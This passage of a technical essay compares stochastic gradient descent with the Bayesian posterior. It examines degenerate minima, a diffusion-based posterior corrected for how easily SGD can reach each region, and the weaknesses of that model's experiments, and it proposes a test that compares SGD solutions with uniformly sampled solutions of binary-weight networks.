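Their models predict $f(w)\,x$ from an input $x$, where $f$ is a polynomial. Suppose the target is zero plus random noise $\epsilon$. At a minimum with $f(w)=0$, the gradient of the squared loss on one example is proportional to $\epsilon x f'(w)$. If $f(w)=w$, the loss is quadratic and $f'$ equals 1, so the noise keeps the weight moving. If $f(w)=w^2$, the loss is quartic and $f'$ is zero at the minimum, so the gradient noise disappears there.

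Gradient descent also approaches the minimum slowly. Without noise and with a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 takes roughly 20 steps to reach 0.01 when the loss is $w^2$, but about 12,500 when it is $w^4$.

Corlouer and Macé then compared SGD with the low-temperature posterior, which in each of their examples concentrates on the most degenerate minimum as data accumulate:

- When one minimum was quadratic and the other degenerate, SGD with a large enough step size escaped from the quadratic minimum and moved to the degenerate one, in agreement with the posterior.
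- When both were degenerate to different degrees, runs that started near the less degenerate one never left it during the simulations.
- When a line of minima led to a more degenerate point and the loss was quadratic across the line, noise pushed SGD off the line and the gradient then moved it towards the point. The results resembled the posterior, though not exactly at any finite time.
- When the line was degenerate in both directions, SGD stopped near it and stayed spread out along it, although no barrier separated it from the most degenerate point.

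So SGD can differ from the posterior, but in the opposite direction from the perceptron. In these landscapes, the posterior favours the point with the most room around it, and SGD may stop before reaching that point. At least in one or two dimensions, then, SGD does not generally find solutions in denser regions than the posterior does. Real networks have many more directions, some of which might let SGD escape, and activation functions can make their outputs nonlinear in the data.

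### A posterior corrected for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to describe the difference between SGD and the posterior with a single correction. They compare SGD late in training to a liquid seeping through porous rock. The pores are the low-loss weights, and narrow passages slow the movement. Ordinary diffusion carries a particle a distance proportional to the square root of time. They observed slower growth, of the form

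$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting weights. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how the volume of the pores scales. The spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how quickly SGD spreads into that volume.

The model leads to an effective diffusion coefficient

$$D_\xi = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale over which one averages the movement. If SGD settles into a steady state in a region where $D_\xi$ is constant, its distribution there is proportional to

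$$e^{-\gamma L_m(w)/D_\xi},$$

where $L_m$ is the average log loss on $m$ examples and $\gamma$ the learning rate. The likelihood is $e^{-mL_m(w)}$. One therefore recovers the posterior by raising SGD's distribution to the power $mD_\xi/\gamma$ and multiplying by the prior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this as a posterior tempered according to how easily SGD can reach each region.

The result holds only for large batches, small learning rates and a learning coefficient that stays nearly constant within the region. It covers plain SGD but not adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The conference abstract adds the condition that a local steady state exists, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker concede that noisy labels could prevent SGD from reaching one.

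The most doubtful step replaces noise that differs between directions with a single number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise is proportional to the curvature, then prove that a small enough learning rate or a large enough batch makes the noise as close to equal in all directions as one likes. But both changes do this by shrinking all the noise towards zero. If one direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, it also has 10,000 times the noise, whatever the learning rate, and this ratio determines the shape of the steady state.

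Accessibility is nonetheless the right idea for expressing what happens in the perceptron. Let $R$ be a region of weight space and write

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(R) \propto a(R)\,P_{\text{posterior}}(R),$$

where $a(R)$ measures how easily training reaches the region. In the earlier example with a thousand weights, $e^{300}$ solutions of one kind outnumbered $e^{200}$ of another. If the larger group is isolated and the smaller one crowded, an algorithm that returns crowded solutions must favour them by a factor of more than $e^{100}$.

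The steady-state formula does not provide such a factor. Every solution has zero training errors, so if $L_m$ counts errors, the formula gives every solution in a region the same probability. It also applies only within one region, whereas the perceptron results concern which region an algorithm reaches. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that SGD concentrates in some areas because it can't reasonably reach others, but a theory of $a(R)$ would have to include where training starts and the path it takes.

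Their experiments don't test this choice either. They trained 500 small networks on 512 examples to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They approximated the posterior with Langevin sampling and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD's most common cluster differed from the posterior's, but after the correction the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical).

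However, each sampling chain started from a solution that SGD had found, chosen for its low loss and low learning coefficient. If most of the posterior lay in regions that SGD never reaches, these chains would be unlikely to find it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the scale $\xi=0.5$ after checking how well different values matched SGD's results, so the agreement partly reflects that choice. Each network also received only about 800 updates, which is few for testing a theory of long-run behaviour.

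The diffusion measurements are more extensive but also leave room for doubt. For a language model with 15 million weights, the fitted exponent is about 0.32, so a thousand times more steps would increase the distance about ninefold, compared with 32-fold for ordinary diffusion. For the image network ResNet18, the increase would be 3 per cent. But $d_s$ comes from fitting the same distances, so a change in the learning coefficient $\lambda$ would only change the fitted $d_s$. The good fits support a power law but don't show that $\lambda$ determines its exponent.

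### An experiment that could decide the question

A more decisive test would compare SGD's solutions with uniformly drawn solutions of the same network, on the same data, in more than their test error. It could go as follows:

1. Take a network with a few thousand binary weights and run the Wang–Landau search. Save the solutions it visits and weight them by the estimated counts, so that each solution has the same probability.
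2. Train the network with a binary version of SGD from many random starting points.
3. For each solution in both groups, flip $k$ randomly chosen weights many times and record how often the network still fits the data. Multiplying this fraction by the number of settings at distance $k$ gives an estimate of the number of solutions there, and hence of the local entropy.
4. Compare how often two networks disagree on new inputs when both come from SGD, when both are uniform draws, and when there is one of each.
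5. Compare test errors, and include the majority vote of the uniform draws.

If SGD's solutions had more solutions nearby and lower errors than uniformly drawn ones, the network would behave like the perceptron. If the number of nearby solutions differed but the functions did not, the flat measure could still predict what the network does. The vote would show whether the error of SGD's solutions is closer to that of the posterior average than to that of a single sample.

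The test needs a network large enough for solutions to be isolated. A computer can list all 33 million settings of 25 binary weights, but in a perceptron of that size with 10 patterns, the teacher has about six other solutions one flip away. With 5,000 weights and the same ratio of patterns to weights, the expected number of such neighbours is below 0.0001. Counting neighbours then becomes difficult, because about $10^{30}$ settings lie ten flips from any solution. Even if $10^{23}$ of them were solutions, a million random trials would probably find none, so measuring sparse surroundings would require belief propagation or a second Wang–Landau search.

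Pakman and colleagues come closest to this design. They estimated the test accuracy of uniformly drawn solutions and trained the same networks by gradient descent, but they did not measure local entropy or compare individual functions. Their saved searches could in principle provide the uniform sample for both measurements.

A test of ordinary SGD would also need continuous weights and the posterior defined by SGD's loss. The sampler must start independently of SGD's solutions and run until chains from different starting points agree. Otherwise, it could miss the same regions as SGD, and the two would seem to match.
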